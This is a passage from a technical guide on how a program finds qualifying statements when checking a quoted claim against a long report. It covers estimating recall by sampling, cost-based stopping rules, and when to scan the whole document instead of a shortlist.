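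Readers also miss some qualifications. If the reader recognized only 90% of those in the sample, the chance of finding none when there were three would rise from about 4% to 6%. It would rise much further if the reader saw sentences without their context.

Error rates therefore have to be estimated from many documents. Suppose a program has searched 200 reports of this length and found 240 qualifying statements. Someone reads 30 discarded sentences from each report, 6,000 of the 90,000 discarded in total, and finds four that qualify a claim. That suggests the program missed about 60 qualifying statements, for a recall of about 80%. Because this estimate is based on only four sentences, the true number of misses could plausibly be from about 16 to 154, which puts recall between 61% and 94%.

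If misses are concentrated just below the cut-off, sampling more heavily there can narrow the range, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. The sample still needs some sentences from the bottom of the ranking, since sentence 310 scored zero against the claim.

It may be more useful to have several people read fewer reports in full and mark every qualification. The marks show how many of these statements the filter would have passed at each value of k, which helps in both choosing k and estimating recall. Giving the judge each marked statement once in a shortlist and once in the whole report would also test the assumption about long input.

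### Stopping rules

A program working down a ranked list should judge another batch only if:

chance that the batch contains a missed qualification × judge's recall × cost of a miss > cost of judging the batch

If reading a batch of ten candidates costs $0.03, recall is 0.90, and a miss costs $50, reading another batch is worthwhile only when the chance that it contains a statement qualifying or contradicting the claim exceeds 1 in 1,500. The program can estimate this chance from reports that people have read in full. If a miss costs only $1, the chance has to exceed 1 in 30, so the program will stop much sooner.

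A program shouldn't follow the rule through the whole list ten sentences at a time. Judging the remaining 490 sentences that way would cost about $1.47, because every batch adds charges for instructions, surrounding sentences and answers. Scanning the same sentences costs $0.12.

The program could also stop after, say, 20 irrelevant candidates in a row, which works if relevant sentences become steadily rarer further down the ranking. But when the quoted claim is the query, the first 20 candidates could all be restatements or general remarks about relapse, and the program would stop before it reached the note to Table 3.

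One serious qualification is enough to show that the quotation doesn't support the conclusion. Given sentence 310, the doctor can't rely on the 40% for a 70-year-old, whatever else is in the report. But a program has to keep searching to rewrite the conclusion correctly. If it stopped at sentence 310, it might report that the treatment lowers relapse in patients under 65 without mentioning that the difference had disappeared by month twelve.

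Scans need a stopping rule too, because one reading may not find everything. Suppose the first reading finds 90% of the qualifications and each further reading finds half of what remains. With the earlier assumptions, the second reading is worth 25 cents, the third about 13, the fourth 6 and the fifth 3. A reading of the cached report costs 4.4 cents, so the program should stop after the fourth. Repeated readings by one model tend to miss the same things, so it may make sense to stop earlier or switch models.

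Scanning all of a single document is the sensible default if the judge handles long input well and a miss would cost more than a few dollars. The case for a full scan is stronger when a program must check several claims against the document, or when nobody has measured the filter's recall on similar documents.

Scanning a million tokens of text once with Opus 5.5 costs $4. With the recalls used here, that is worth paying for a single claim only if missing a relevant statement would cost more than about $220. If a miss would cost less, a shortlist is reasonable, provided the program always adds the table notes, limitations and corrections to it. If many claims need checking against the same text, each later scan costs only $0.20 in cached input, which makes reading everything affordable.
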